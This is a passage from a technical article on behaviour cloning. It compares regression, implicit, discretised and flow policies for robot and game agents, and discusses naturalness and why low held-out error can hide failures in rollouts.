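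Ta and colleagues then tried to widen the valleys of the energy function, but this did not improve on the original method. They also modelled observations and actions jointly. This model fitted the training data within a few epochs but generalised very poorly, because training treated every unseen observation as a negative example.

Their explanation is that the loss really measures how much the observation reveals about the action. This quantity, the mutual information, is

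I(o; a) = H(a) − H(a | o)

where H(a) is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the observation and H(a | o) is what remains afterwards. Minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on I, but only if the counterexamples are independent draws from the overall distribution of actions. In the swerve example, half of such draws would be right turns, so training would constantly compare the two sides. Counterexamples near +1 alone would teach the policy how precisely to steer left, but not when to steer right.

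Ta and colleagues trained a second model to supply counterexamples of this kind. In preliminary tests on the particle task, it did about as well as the incorrect formula. They suspect that high mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

### Discretised actions

A policy can also produce a jump by dividing the range of actions into bins. The network gives each bin a probability, and the policy returns the centre of the most probable one. The action then switches at full strength even when the probabilities change gradually, as it does when picking the largest-weight curve in Bishop's mixture density network. A policy that sampled from the probabilities would still steer at full rate but would sometimes choose the wrong side.

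Dividing actions into bins makes them less precise. With K equal bins between −1 and 1, the error can be as large as 1/K. For a robot command that ranges over 10 centimetres, 30 bins allow errors of up to 1.7 millimetres, too much for a fixture with a tolerance of 1 millimetre. With 256 bins the largest error is 0.2 millimetres, but a robot with seven action dimensions then has 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible combinations. A network can avoid listing them all by predicting one dimension after another, but this takes more computation per action.

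*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes how later policies dealt with this. The behaviour transformer predicts a class of action, then refines it with another network. This keeps the jump between classes and restores fine control within each class. More recent robot policies have replaced discretised actions (tokens) with diffusion or flow to handle continuous actions better. Tokens remain in use, however. FAST (Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) turns actions into tokens for large robot policies that take images and language as input.

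### Flow and regression in the same networks

The main experiments in *Much Ado About Noising*, which Pan and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, compare flow policies with regression. To train a flow policy, they mix the recorded action a with random noise z:

aₜ = ta + (1 − t)z

The network takes this mixture, t and the observation as input, and learns to predict the direction a − z. At run time the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted directions, here in nine steps.

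Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network than the regression policy, but Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both. For regression, they set the noise and t to zero and trained the network to output the action directly. They tested three architectures, each with about 20 million parameters, and also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy. Inputs across the 28 benchmarks included states, images, point clouds and language instructions.

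When each method used its best architecture, flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of benchmarks. These were mainly tasks that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where a robot has to assemble a small frame and hang a tool on it. The table gives success rates on Tool-Hang with state input, averaged over several training runs and checkpoints:

| Architecture | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
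| Convolutional network (Chi-UNet) | 64% | 70% |
| Transformer (Chi-Transformer) | 36% | 54% |
| Transformer (Sudeep-DiT) | 39% | 75% |

Changing the architecture altered regression's success by up to 28 points. Pan and colleagues say the convolutional network tends to smooth actions, yet regression did best with it on a task that demands precision. Success on such tasks is therefore a poor measure of how sharply a policy responds.

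### Tests for several valid actions

A common explanation for why generative policies succeed is that they can represent several valid actions. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

They first sampled many actions from flow policies in states that seemed to offer a choice. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, they chose a state in which going left and going right are equally good. The sampled paths all went to the same side. The samples did not form separate groups on the other two tasks either.

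Next they replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. In the swerve example with the coin-tossing demonstrator, averaging would make a good policy hit the obstacle. On the robot tasks it made little difference. Success fell from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang and by 2 points on each of the other tasks.

Finally, Pan and colleagues removed random choice from the data by running a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero and training new policies on the successful runs. On Tool-Hang, flow's success rate fell from 78% to 72% and regression's rose from 58% to 64%, which narrowed the gap from 20 points to 8. The researchers stress that a gap remained, but more than half of the original gap disappeared, so some of flow's original advantage may come from variation in the human demonstrations.

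The new data also came from a different demonstrator, a cloned network, which may already have smoothed the sharpest human responses and so made them easier to copy.

A further experiment with smaller networks tells against multimodality as the main cause. Pan and colleagues added random delays to a demonstrating policy to imitate the pauses in human data, which create several valid actions for the same state. Averaged over the three architectures, the results on Tool-Hang were as follows:

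| Demonstrator | Regression | Flow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 35% | 64% | 29 points |
| Flow policy without noise | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| Policy with delays | 44% | 52% | 8 points |
| Policy with delays and noise | 38% | 49% | 11 points |

If the ability to represent several actions explained flow's advantage, the delays should have increased it.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the data are too sparse for conflicting actions to occur at nearly the same observation. Regression and flow policies can then both treat a choice as a rapid switch in action between states. In the kitchen task, where the demonstrators completed subtasks in varying orders, the two kinds of policy produced a similar variety of orders over 1,000 runs.

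### Whether flow can switch faster

Even if both kinds of policy can learn rapid switches, a flow policy might learn them better, because its nine passes through a network could act like a deeper network. Pan and colleagues tested this by training a four-layer network on 1,024 points from the function y = sin(1/x), which oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero.

Regression averaged out the fast oscillations. The flow policy did the same when its noise was fixed at zero, and with random noise its outputs scattered instead of following the curve. Its extra steps did not overcome spectral bias in this test. However, the test has many switches close together, and a policy with one isolated switch might behave differently.

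They also prove a limit. It assumes that the actions for each observation follow a κ-log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a density of the form e^(−V), where V curves upwards with a curvature of at least κ everywhere, so it has a single peak. A bell curve with variance 1/κ is an example. If the flow's velocity changes by at most L per unit change in the observation, then for any fixed noise

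‖∂π/∂o‖ ≤ L √(1 + 1/κ)

In the proof, a small change in the observation alters the velocity at every step, and later steps can enlarge the resulting difference. With a single peak, neighbouring paths cannot spread far apart, and the square root limits how much the difference can grow.

Suppose the actions in the swerve example vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that κ = 100. A velocity field with L = 20 allows a slope of at most 20.1, so the transition band must be at least almost 0.1 wide, about the same as for the regression clone. Extra integration steps cannot make it narrower.

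The assumption may not hold near the switch, where a flow policy might treat the left and right turns in neighbouring recordings as two options for the same offset. Its distribution would then have two peaks, paths on either side of the divide would move apart, and the limit would not apply. For a fixed noise input, a very small change in offset could switch the action from one turn to the other. Every action would be at full strength, but close to x = 0 its direction would depend largely on the noise.

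Pan and colleagues also measured how sensitive trained policies are. They picked the 100 states with the most ambiguous actions, added small random changes to the demonstrated action, executed the result and recorded how much the policy's next action changed. Executing the changed actions ensures that the robot can reach every state in the test. Regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies in every comparison, scoring 1.71 against 1.41 on Tool-Hang and 0.90 against 0.45 on Push-T, both with state input. The values varied a lot, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

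The calculation divides the change in the policy's next action by the change in the executed action, rather than by the change in the observation, so these figures are not strictly Lipschitz constants. In the swerve example, changing the action by 0.1 shifts the offset by 0.001, which changes the clone's next action by 0.02 inside the band. The clone would score 0.2, although its Lipschitz constant is 20. The figures for two policies can still be compared on the same task, because the robot's dynamics are the same for both. But high sensitivity may reflect erratic behaviour as well as correct sharp responses.

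### A regression policy with two steps

To find out what does help on precise tasks, Pan and colleagues took the flow policy apart. They ended up with the minimal iterative policy, which passes through the network twice and learns no distribution. Its training loss is

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

where the last input tells the network which step it is on. In one term the network predicts the action from the observation alone, and in the other it also sees a slightly noisy copy of the correct action. At run time the policy makes a first prediction â₀, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back in:

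â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9)

| Policy | Passes through the network | Success on Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 46% |
| Regression with a random extra input in training | 1 | 54% |
| Two passes, no noise in training | 2 | 33% |
| Minimal iterative policy | 2 | 74% |
| Flow | 9 | 66% |

Neither noise nor a second pass was enough alone. Removing the first prediction's own term from the loss also lowered success, from 80% to 42% in a separate comparison. Pan and colleagues suggest that the noise prepares the second pass for imperfect predictions from the first.

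The second pass could in principle sharpen a weak response. At x = 0.02 in the swerve example, a first prediction of 0.4 becomes an input of 0.36. The training inputs are close to 0.9 or −0.9, with noise of 0.1. If the two turns are equally likely, the best estimate from this input alone is tanh(90 × 0.36), which is 1 to many decimal places. But the network has almost no training inputs between about −0.6 and 0.6. If it joins the two sides with a straight line, it returns 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which is better than 0.4 but still too weak. The result again depends on how the network fills a gap in the demonstrations, though the gap is now between actions rather than offsets. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether the second pass sharpened responses.

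### Staying close to demonstrated actions

Held-out error did not explain the results. With the Sudeep-DiT network, nine-step flow succeeded in 76% of Tool-Hang runs and regression in 20%, even though flow had the larger error (0.080 versus 0.063). With the convolutional network, increasing the flow steps from one to nine raised success from 36% to 58% but left the error at 0.053.

Pan and colleagues therefore looked at states slightly away from the demonstrations. For each one they found the nearest training states and put the actions recorded there into the columns of a matrix A. The off-manifold norm is the distance from the predicted action a to the nearest linear combination of these actions:

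min_c ‖a − Ac‖

A low value means the prediction resembles some mixture of nearby demonstrated actions. Pan and colleagues report lower values for flow and the minimal iterative policy than for regression. They call this resemblance manifold adherence and propose that it explains the higher success rates.

Manifold adherence does not imply sharp responses. The off-manifold norm can detect an action that no combination of the neighbouring actions would produce, but it is always zero for a mixture of two of them. In the swerve example, the neighbouring actions at x = 0 are −1 and +1, so driving straight at the obstacle, which is their average, gets a perfect score.

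It is also a rough guide to which actions work. A policy that averaged the actions of the five nearest neighbours succeeded in at most 12% of Tool-Hang runs, which is also evidence that the flow policy doesn't succeed on that task by lookup.

Pan and colleagues do not know why flow would stay closer to the manifold of demonstrated actions than regression, since a well-trained regression network should learn the same structure. They analysed a simplified linear version of the two-step policy to see whether a preference for small weights could be the cause. In that version, the strongest patterns in the actions shrank most, whereas staying on the manifold would require keeping them. They can also only guess why staying on the manifold improves rollouts. One possibility is that on precise tasks, errors in some directions do much more harm than errors in others.

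Their small-scale experiments complicate the explanation further. A one-step variant called straight flow did best on two measures of geometric accuracy in these experiments, but the policy of that name performed about as well as regression on the robot tasks.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Florence and colleagues conclude that implicit policies handle sharp switches better than regression does, while Pan and colleagues conclude that flow policies handle them no better than regression does. These findings are compatible because they concern different forms of policy. Pan and colleagues mention implicit behaviour cloning as an iterative method that has no added noise or supervised intermediate steps, but they do not test it.

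The mathematics is compatible too. A distribution proportional to e^(−E) is log-concave when the energy is convex in the action, which means that it has only one valley. Suppose the energy is smooth, its curvature in the action is at least κ, and its slope ∂E/∂u changes by at most M per unit of x. At the minimum ∂E/∂u = 0, and differentiating this condition gives

|du/dx| ≤ M/κ

so an implicit policy with a single valley cannot jump either. The energy for the swerve example can jump only because it has a second valley at the wrong turn, which at x = 0.02 is just 0.02 higher than the correct one. Sampling from e^(−E) would often produce the wrong turn there, whereas taking the minimum always gives the correct one. The sharp switch therefore depends on having two valleys and on always choosing the lower one.

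It is less certain how much this helps a real robot. Pan and colleagues found that matching the networks removed most of flow's apparent advantage over regression, and Florence and colleagues did not match their comparisons as closely. Their one-dimensional fits are good evidence that training can produce a sharp switch. On the robot tasks, however, they measured success, and neither group compared how abruptly a robot policy switched with how abruptly its demonstrator did.

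## When smoothed behaviour looks unnatural, and when smoothness is wanted

Behavioural faithfulness, task success and naturalness are separate properties of a cloned policy. Behavioural faithfulness means doing what the demonstrator does, at the same time and with the same strength. Task success requires only the right outcome. Naturalness means looking right to an observer, who has often never seen the demonstrator and judges by how people normally move.

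### How the three properties come apart

In the swerve example, a clone could always pick the correct side but steer at only 0.7 of the demonstrator's full rate. Its offset would change by 0.105 in 15 steps, just enough to pass every obstacle safely, even from x = 0. A passenger who had never ridden with the demonstrator might not notice anything odd.

Each property can also hold when the other two fail:

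| Case | Faithful? | Successful? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game agent that learned by trial and error, and that people recognise as a machine | No, it had no demonstrator | Yes | No |
| An exact copy of the swerve demonstrator that starts at x = 0.02, when a wider obstacle requires an offset of 0.2 | Yes | No, it ends at 0.17 | Probably not, as it always steers at full rate |
| A clone that bumps into a wall and wanders off, although its demonstrator went straight to the goal | No | No | Possibly, since distracted players do this too |

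Success and faithfulness also diverge in measured results. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 566 human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, each with four tasks such as opening a microwave. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare the states a policy visited with those in the demonstrations. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set.

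An ordinary diffusion policy completed four tasks in 77% of runs, and the distance between its states and the human states was 0.340. Pearce and colleagues then had the same policy draw 100 actions at each step and execute the most typical one. Success rose to 89%, but the distance rose to 0.418. Choosing typical actions avoids bad ones, but it also makes the policy favour fewer task orders than people used.

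### What an observer could notice

Suppose a driver always brakes at full strength from exactly 20 metres before a junction, and a clone spreads that change evenly over the 10 metres centred on that point. The clone starts braking 5 metres early, at 25 metres, and reaches full strength 5 metres late, at 15. In between, it brakes at strengths the driver never used. If the driver braked only from 20 to 14 metres and the clone blurred both ends in the same way, its braking would never exceed 60% of full strength.

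Hesitation is most likely where the demonstrator had to choose. In one kitchen run, Pearce and colleagues drew 200 actions from a diffusion policy at each step. At the start, some of the arm's movements formed two clusters, one for reaching towards the kettle and one for the microwave. Eleven steps later, the arm was moving towards the kettle and only one cluster remained. A policy that averaged the two clusters would start by moving towards neither object, and one that kept changing its choice would waver between them.

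Some of these signs, such as an arm wavering between two objects, are visible without any knowledge of the demonstrator. But a turn at 70% of the demonstrator's rate looks wrong only to someone who knows how quickly the demonstrator turned, or who expects a faster turn in that situation.

### Smooth movements can still be too slow

People usually move smoothly themselves, so smoothness alone cannot explain why a clone looks wrong. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed the minimum-jerk model of arm movements. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. In the model, the hand moves in the way that minimises the total squared jerk over the duration T:

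∫₀ᵀ (d³x/dt³)² dt

For a movement over a distance D, with no speed or acceleration at either end, the solution is

x(t) = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T

The speed follows a symmetrical bell curve that peaks halfway through, at 1.875 D/T. Flash and Hogan found that this curve closely matched how people moved their hands between points on a flat surface.

Suppose a person reaches 30 centimetres in half a second and a clone takes a full second. Both movements follow the formula, but the person's peak speed is about 112 centimetres per second and the clone's is about 56. The total squared jerk is 720D²/T⁵ for distance D and duration T, so the clone's is 1/32 of the person's. The clone's movement is therefore much smoother by the model's measure, but it may look sluggish.

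Averaging can produce the same effect. Suppose the person is equally likely to start the half-second reach at once or a quarter of a second later, and the policy's observation does not show which. A regression policy that predicts the hand's speed from the time elapsed returns the average of the two bell curves, which is a single smooth movement that lasts 0.75 seconds and peaks at 56% of the person's peak speed.

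A sharp response can therefore also be smooth. A driver's swerve may be a fluid movement of the hands that is much quicker than the rest of the drive. If a clone of that driver looks unnatural, it is more likely because it turns at the wrong moment or too weakly. Experiments in which people judged game agents provide a limited test of this explanation.

### Two experiments with human judges

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people pairs of short videos from a 3D video game. In each video, a character crossed a large map to reach one of 16 possible goals. People controlled some of the characters, and agents controlled the others. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, so they were not clones. One agent received only a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction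 and distance of the goal. The other also received a coarse depth image.

Each judge saw ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and one of the agents, and the judge chose which video was more likely to be human. The 30 judges who saw the agent with the depth image picked the person 84% of the time, and the 30 who saw the simpler agent did so 77% of the time. Both agents reached the goal reliably, but that did not make them look human. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) also stresses that skill is not enough, and adds that simple measures such as counting collisions miss finer details.

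In the remaining four pairs, judges compared the two agents with each other. They mostly found the agent with the depth image more human-like, even though it had been slightly easier to tell apart from a person. The preference was stronger in one group of judges (78%) than in the other (62%). Devlin and colleagues suggest that such judgements may depend on what else the judges have seen.

Devlin and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish the agents from people. One network received only the character's position at single moments, and a majority vote over these moments classified each recording. It classified 85% of the test recordings correctly, as did a network that processed positions in sequence. A single position contains no information about how quickly a character turns, so the agents must have differed from people in where they went, and not just in timing and peak speed.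 The judges may have relied on other signs.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, tried to build an agent that judges could not tell apart from a person. In two earlier agents, they saw wild camera swings, sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls, and movement that was sometimes too slow. They trained a new agent with a penalty for each of these faults. They also gave it six turning angles to each side, from 18 to 90 degrees, while the earlier agents had three, from 30 to 90. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal.

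Online judges then compared each agent with a person in six pairs of videos and chose the one that moved more as a human would in the real world:

| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Agent with depth image | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| New agent | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

An agent passed if the interval included 0.5, the score expected from pure guessing. Only the new agent passed. This criterion is coarse because each judge's score is a multiple of one sixth. Even if every judge had a 55% chance of spotting the person in each pair, the expected median would be three out of six.

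### Did smoothness make the difference?

Milani and colleagues classified 395 of the judges' written explanations, following earlier work. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) had examined hundreds of assessments of an agent that passed such a test. In the 2023 study, smoothness accounted for about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and about 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like. Judges generally associated smooth movement with people, but the less accurate judges were more likely to treat it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person.

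These explanations do not settle the question of timing and peaks, because the smoothness category was broad and included both running in straight lines and jerky or zigzag movement. It was also often unclear whether the judges were assessing how a player would control the character or how a person would move in the real world. Of 53 explanations that Milani and colleagues checked, 11 were about the former, 2 were about the latter, and 40 could have meant either.

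None of these studies shows that smoothing itself makes behaviour look unnatural. The new agent turned more smoothly, but it also had penalties for collisions and slow movement, and any of these changes could have helped it pass. The earlier agents also turned too abruptly, which is the opposite of a smoothed clone's fault. To isolate the cause, judges would have to compare versions of the same run that differ only in the strength of a turn or only in its timing.

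Pearce and colleagues give some indirect evidence about timing. They measured how closely policies matched a skilled player of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, rather than using judges. The policies learned from 45,000 recorded moments of mouse movements and clicks. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the policies' actions and the player's, first for single actions and then for one-second sequences. The score is the number of opponents eliminated per minute.

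| Policy | Score | Distance, single actions | Distance, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 17.8 | 5.5 | 28.1 |
| Action clusters with a learned correction | 16.8 | 3.8 | 29.2 |
| Diffusion with extra denoising steps | 24.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Samples of the player's own data | 36.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The cluster policy was closest to the player in its mix of single actions but furthest from the player when actions were compared over a full second. A policy can use roughly the right proportions of quick and slow movements and still combine them wrongly over time. The evidence is thin, with only three ten-minute runs per policy. The measure also doesn't account for what was happening in the game, so a policy that replayed random seconds of the recording would score almost perfectly, even though it would rarely aim at an opponent.

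### A camera that should not react too fast

Sharp responses are undesirable in some tasks. Le, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction*, trained a policy to aim a camera for sports broadcasts. The policy took noisy estimates of the players' positions as input and learned from the camera angles chosen by a professional operator. If the camera followed every change in the estimates, the picture would jitter. Le and colleagues therefore preferred fluid movements with adequate framing to constant corrections aimed at perfect tracking.

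They restricted the policy to smooth behaviour by design. In the simplest version, the policy combines a prediction f for the current situation x with the previous camera angle a:

π(x, a) = (f(x, a) + λa) / (1 + λ)

A larger λ keeps the camera closer to its previous angle. In the experiments, f was a set of regression trees, and a linear prediction from the camera's recent angles replaced a.

In the simple version, if f depends only on x and its errors are independent from step to step, the formula reduces jitter by a factor of √(1 + 2λ). But after a sudden jump, the policy's shortfall adds up over the following steps to λ times the size of the jump. With λ = 4, jitter falls to a third, but the camera follows a jump with the same delay as the copycat policy that returns 80% of its previous action. That delay is dangerous for a vehicle that has to swerve, but acceptable for a camera because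 its operator moves it gradually anyway.

Training takes several rounds, because the policy's own past angles affect its later ones. In each round, Le and colleagues ran the current policy on the recorded game and collected its angles a. They then trained a new policy on targets between these and the operator's angles a*:

â = σa + (1 − σ)a*

In early rounds σ is large, so the targets bring the camera back to the operator's angle gradually. Later σ shrinks towards zero. Le and colleagues prove that gradual targets can be necessary, because if the current policy is far from the operator, training directly on a* produces a policy that violates the smoothness limit.

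They then averaged the new policy with the previous one, giving the new policy the weight

β = (previous policy's error) / (previous policy's error + new policy's error)

If the previous policy's error is three times as large as the new one's, the new policy gets a weight of 0.75.

After fewer than ten rounds, the policy followed the operator's angles smoothly and accurately, while a policy without the restriction moved much less smoothly. Le and colleagues show this in plots and did not ask viewers to rate the footage, so the results are evidence that the policy faithfully imitates a smooth demonstrator, and only indirect evidence that it makes a better broadcast.

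The method also assumes that the policy's actions do not affect its future external inputs. This holds for a camera, since turning it does not move the players. But in the swerve example, steering changes the obstacle's offset at the next step, so the method's guarantees do not directly apply.

### Noise or part of the behaviour?

Smoothing that removes tremor, slips and measurement errors from human demonstrations can also remove sharp responses, so we need a way to tell that noise from the responses.

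The problem disappears when researchers add the noise themselves. *Neural Probabilistic Motor Primitives for Humanoid Control* (Merel, Hasenclever et al., 2018) combined the skills of 2,707 controllers into a single policy. Each controller made a simulated human body reproduce a few seconds of recorded movement, such as running, jumping or turning. In one version of the method, the researchers added random noise to each controller's actions but recorded the actions it would have taken without the noise. The new policy could then learn how to respond in slightly disturbed states without learning the disturbances, so the movements didn't need smoothing.

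A person's intended action is not on record, so we have to infer it from repetition. Suppose a driver meets the same situation n times, and we measure time t from the moment the obstacle appears. The steering in run i is then

aᵢ(t) = m(t) + eᵢ(t)

where m(t) is the part common to all runs and eᵢ(t) is the rest. Averaging the runs preserves m(t) and reduces independent fluctuations by a factor of √n. If the driver always makes a quick correction of 0.5 and the fluctuations have a typical size of 0.3, then 25 runs reduce them to 0.06 and the correction stands out clearly. A tremor occurs in every run too, but its peaks fall at different times relative to the obstacle and cancel out. This average preserves sharp responses because it combines repetitions of one situation, whereas a smooth policy blends different situations.

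Averaging runs can still obscure real corrections. If the driver reacts at slightly different times in each run, averaging spreads the correction out and weakens it, so we need to align the runs by the start of the response. Swerves to the left and right would also cancel out. We therefore need to know whether a fluctuation matters, which we can test by replaying the run without the fluctuation in a simulator.

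A fluctuation is noise if it does not recur with the situation and removing it does not affect the outcome:

| | Removing it changes the outcome | Removing it does not change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs with the situation | Part of the behaviour, such as a swerve | A matter of style, needed for faithfulness and perhaps for naturalness |
| It does not recur | A free choice or a mistake, to examine run by run | Noise, such as tremor |

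An example of style is strafing, a tactical sideways movement that some of Milani and colleagues' judges considered typical of human players. A character might reach its goal just as well without strafing, but it would look less like a person was controlling it.

The outcome should include the safety margin as well as success or failure. The clone that steers at 0.7 still passes every obstacle, but from x = 0 it clears the required offset by only 0.005, while the demonstrator clears it by 0.05. The clone would hit a slightly wider obstacle, so the missing 30% of the steering matters, even though it would look unnecessary if only success were measured.

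## Why a low held-out error can hide changed behaviour

A cloned policy can have a low held-out error and still react late or weakly at the moments that decide how a run turns out, because the error is an average over the demonstrator's own runs.

### From low error to faithful behaviour

Treating a low held-out error as evidence of behavioural faithfulness relies on an argument like this:

1. On recordings left out of training, the policy's actions differ little from the demonstrator's on average.
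2. All time steps matter equally, so a small average error has small consequences.
3. In use, the policy will meet the states that the demonstrator met.
4. The policy will therefore behave much as the demonstrator does.

The held-out test establishes only the first statement. It doesn't show that all time steps matter equally or that the policy will encounter the same states as the demonstrator. Those are assumptions about the task, and both are false in the swerve example.

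### Some time steps matter more than others

The clone in the swerve example differs from the demonstrator only inside the transition band, which contains 5% of the held-out decisions. Its error there is 1 − 20|x|, which falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edges. With s = 20|x|, the mean squared error inside the band is

∫₀¹ (1 − s)² ds = 1/3

and over all decisions it is 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The demonstrated action is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so its variance is 1. The clone therefore explains 98.3% of the variance in the demonstrated actions, which most people would consider an excellent fit.

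In three quarters of the test runs, steering makes no difference to the outcome. The vehicle starts at least 0.25 from the centre in these runs and can move by at most 0.15 in 15 steps, so it passes safely even if it steers towards the obstacle throughout. The clone's errors are all in the narrow range of offsets where they affect the outcome.

The gentle clone from the previous section, which always picks the correct side but steers at 0.7 of the full rate, never hits the obstacle. Its squared error is nevertheless 0.09 at every offset, more than five times the other clone's average. Held-out error correctly shows that the gentle clone departs from the demonstrator more often, but it does not show that only the other clone ever crashes.

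Real driving data show a similar imbalance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, examined three networks that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right in recordings from real dashboard cameras:

| Network | All moments | Driving straight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 78.0% | 90.0% | 32.4% |
| Image sequence, first version | 81.8% | 90.2% | 49.3% |
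| Image sequence, second version | 83.3% | 90.4% | 50.7% |

All three policies are right about 90% of the time on straight stretches. In turns, the weakest is right less than a third of the time, but its overall accuracy is only about five percentage points below the best.

### The policy's own states

The demonstrator and the clone can start a run in the same place and then spend their time at quite different offsets. Suppose both start at x = 0.001. The demonstrator moves away by 0.01 per step. The clone steers at 20x, so each step multiplies its offset by 1.2:

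xₙ = 0.001 × 1.2ⁿ

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's offset | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.151 |
| Clone's offset | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |

The demonstrator passes 0.05, the edge of the band, after 5 steps. The clone would need 22 steps, but it hits the obstacle after 15, having steered at only about 10% of the full rate on average. The delay depends on the logarithm of the starting offset, so a start ten times closer to the centre adds about 13 steps.

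The clone must leave the band within 10 steps to pass safely, because it needs the remaining 5 steps, at full rate, to get from 0.05 to 0.1. This requires a starting offset of at least 0.05/1.2¹⁰, or about 0.008. The clone therefore fails in 0.8% of runs, while the demonstrator never fails.

The clone's held-out error would be even lower on recordings of the demonstrator's actual runs, which contain fewer offsets near the centre. For three sets of offsets, the table compares the clone's actions with those the demonstrator would take.

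| Offsets used for the comparison | Clone's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly between −1 and 1 | 0.0167 |
| Those in the demonstrator's runs | 0.0020 |
| Those in the clone's own runs | 0.0062 |

The clone explains 99.8% of the variance on realistic recordings, but its error is three times as large on its own runs because it spends more time in the states where it is least accurate.

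### Ross and Bagnell's bound

How much worse can a policy do in rollouts than its held-out error suggests? Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a well-known answer in 2010, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate and refine. Suppose the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's at a share ε of the demonstrator's time steps. In a run of H steps, the expected number of disagreements is Hε, so the chance of at least one is no larger than that. If there is none, the policy's run is identical to the demonstrator's. If there is one, the policy can lose at most R, the largest total reward of a run. The expected loss is therefore bounded by

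J(demonstrator) − J(policy) ≤ R H ε

where J is the average total reward. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the bound becomes H²ε. For a minute of driving with 1,200 decisions, a disagreement rate of one in a thousand gives a bound of 1,440, which is more than the total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

Ross and Bagnell also used a three-state problem to show that the bound cannot be improved in general. Real losses can still be much smaller. In the swerve example, suppose a safe pass earns a reward of 1. The demonstrator makes 1% of its decisions inside the band, so the bound on the failure rate is 1 × 15 × 0.01 = 15%, but the actual rate is 0.8%.

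Part of the difference comes from runs in which the policy recovers from its first disagreement. The DAgger algorithm exploits this by having the demonstrator supply the correct action in states the policy itself visits. If one wrong action can never reduce the total reward by more than μ, the bound for DAgger contains μH in place of RH. This makes the bound much smaller when recovery is easy, but DAgger requires a demonstrator who is still available and willing to label thousands of states.

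### Exponential growth in a stable system

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts any difference between two actions as a disagreement. This is awkward for continuous actions, because a network that steers at 0.999 instead of 1 would count as wrong at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down after a disturbance.

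Their assumptions are favourable to the learner. The system and the demonstrator are deterministic, and the demonstrator's action changes smoothly with the state. The system is also stable in a strong sense. If it runs twice from different starting states x₁ and x₁′ with different actions, the distance between the two runs satisfies

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖, with ρ < 1

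The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially, both when the system runs without feedback and when the demonstrator controls it. The learner has n demonstrations but no model of how the system responds to actions.

For some families of such problems, an algorithm can reach a held-out error proportional to ε = n^(−s/k), which shrinks as demonstrations are added. Here k is the dimension of the part of the demonstrator's rule that is hard to learn, and s measures how smooth that part is. In a rollout of H steps, however, any algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an error of at least

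C₂ min(1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(ML²))

where C₂ is a constant, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and M limits how quickly its slope can change. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result also covers policies that add the same random noise in every state. It does not depend on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and known rewards, faces the same limit.

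The demonstrators in this theorem are smooth, so the theorem does not concern lost sharp turns. A policy can fail in the way it describes without having smoothed anything. The swerve clone also fails, but it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its errors come from the band, and the example isn't stable in the required sense, since a difference in offset between two vehicles never fades if both steer alike.

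### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has a two-dimensional state (p, q), and the action is added to the state at every step. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the states change as follows when nobody acts:

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4p + 0.6q | −0.6p + 0.2q |
| System 2 | −0.9p + 0.6q | 0.2q |

Both systems return to zero if left alone. In System 1, p would grow by 40% per step on its own, but its coupling to q brings it back to zero.

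In the demonstrations that start in this part of the state space, p stays at zero because the demonstrator in both systems adds −0.6q to p, which cancels the coupling. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, and they contain responses to q but none to p.

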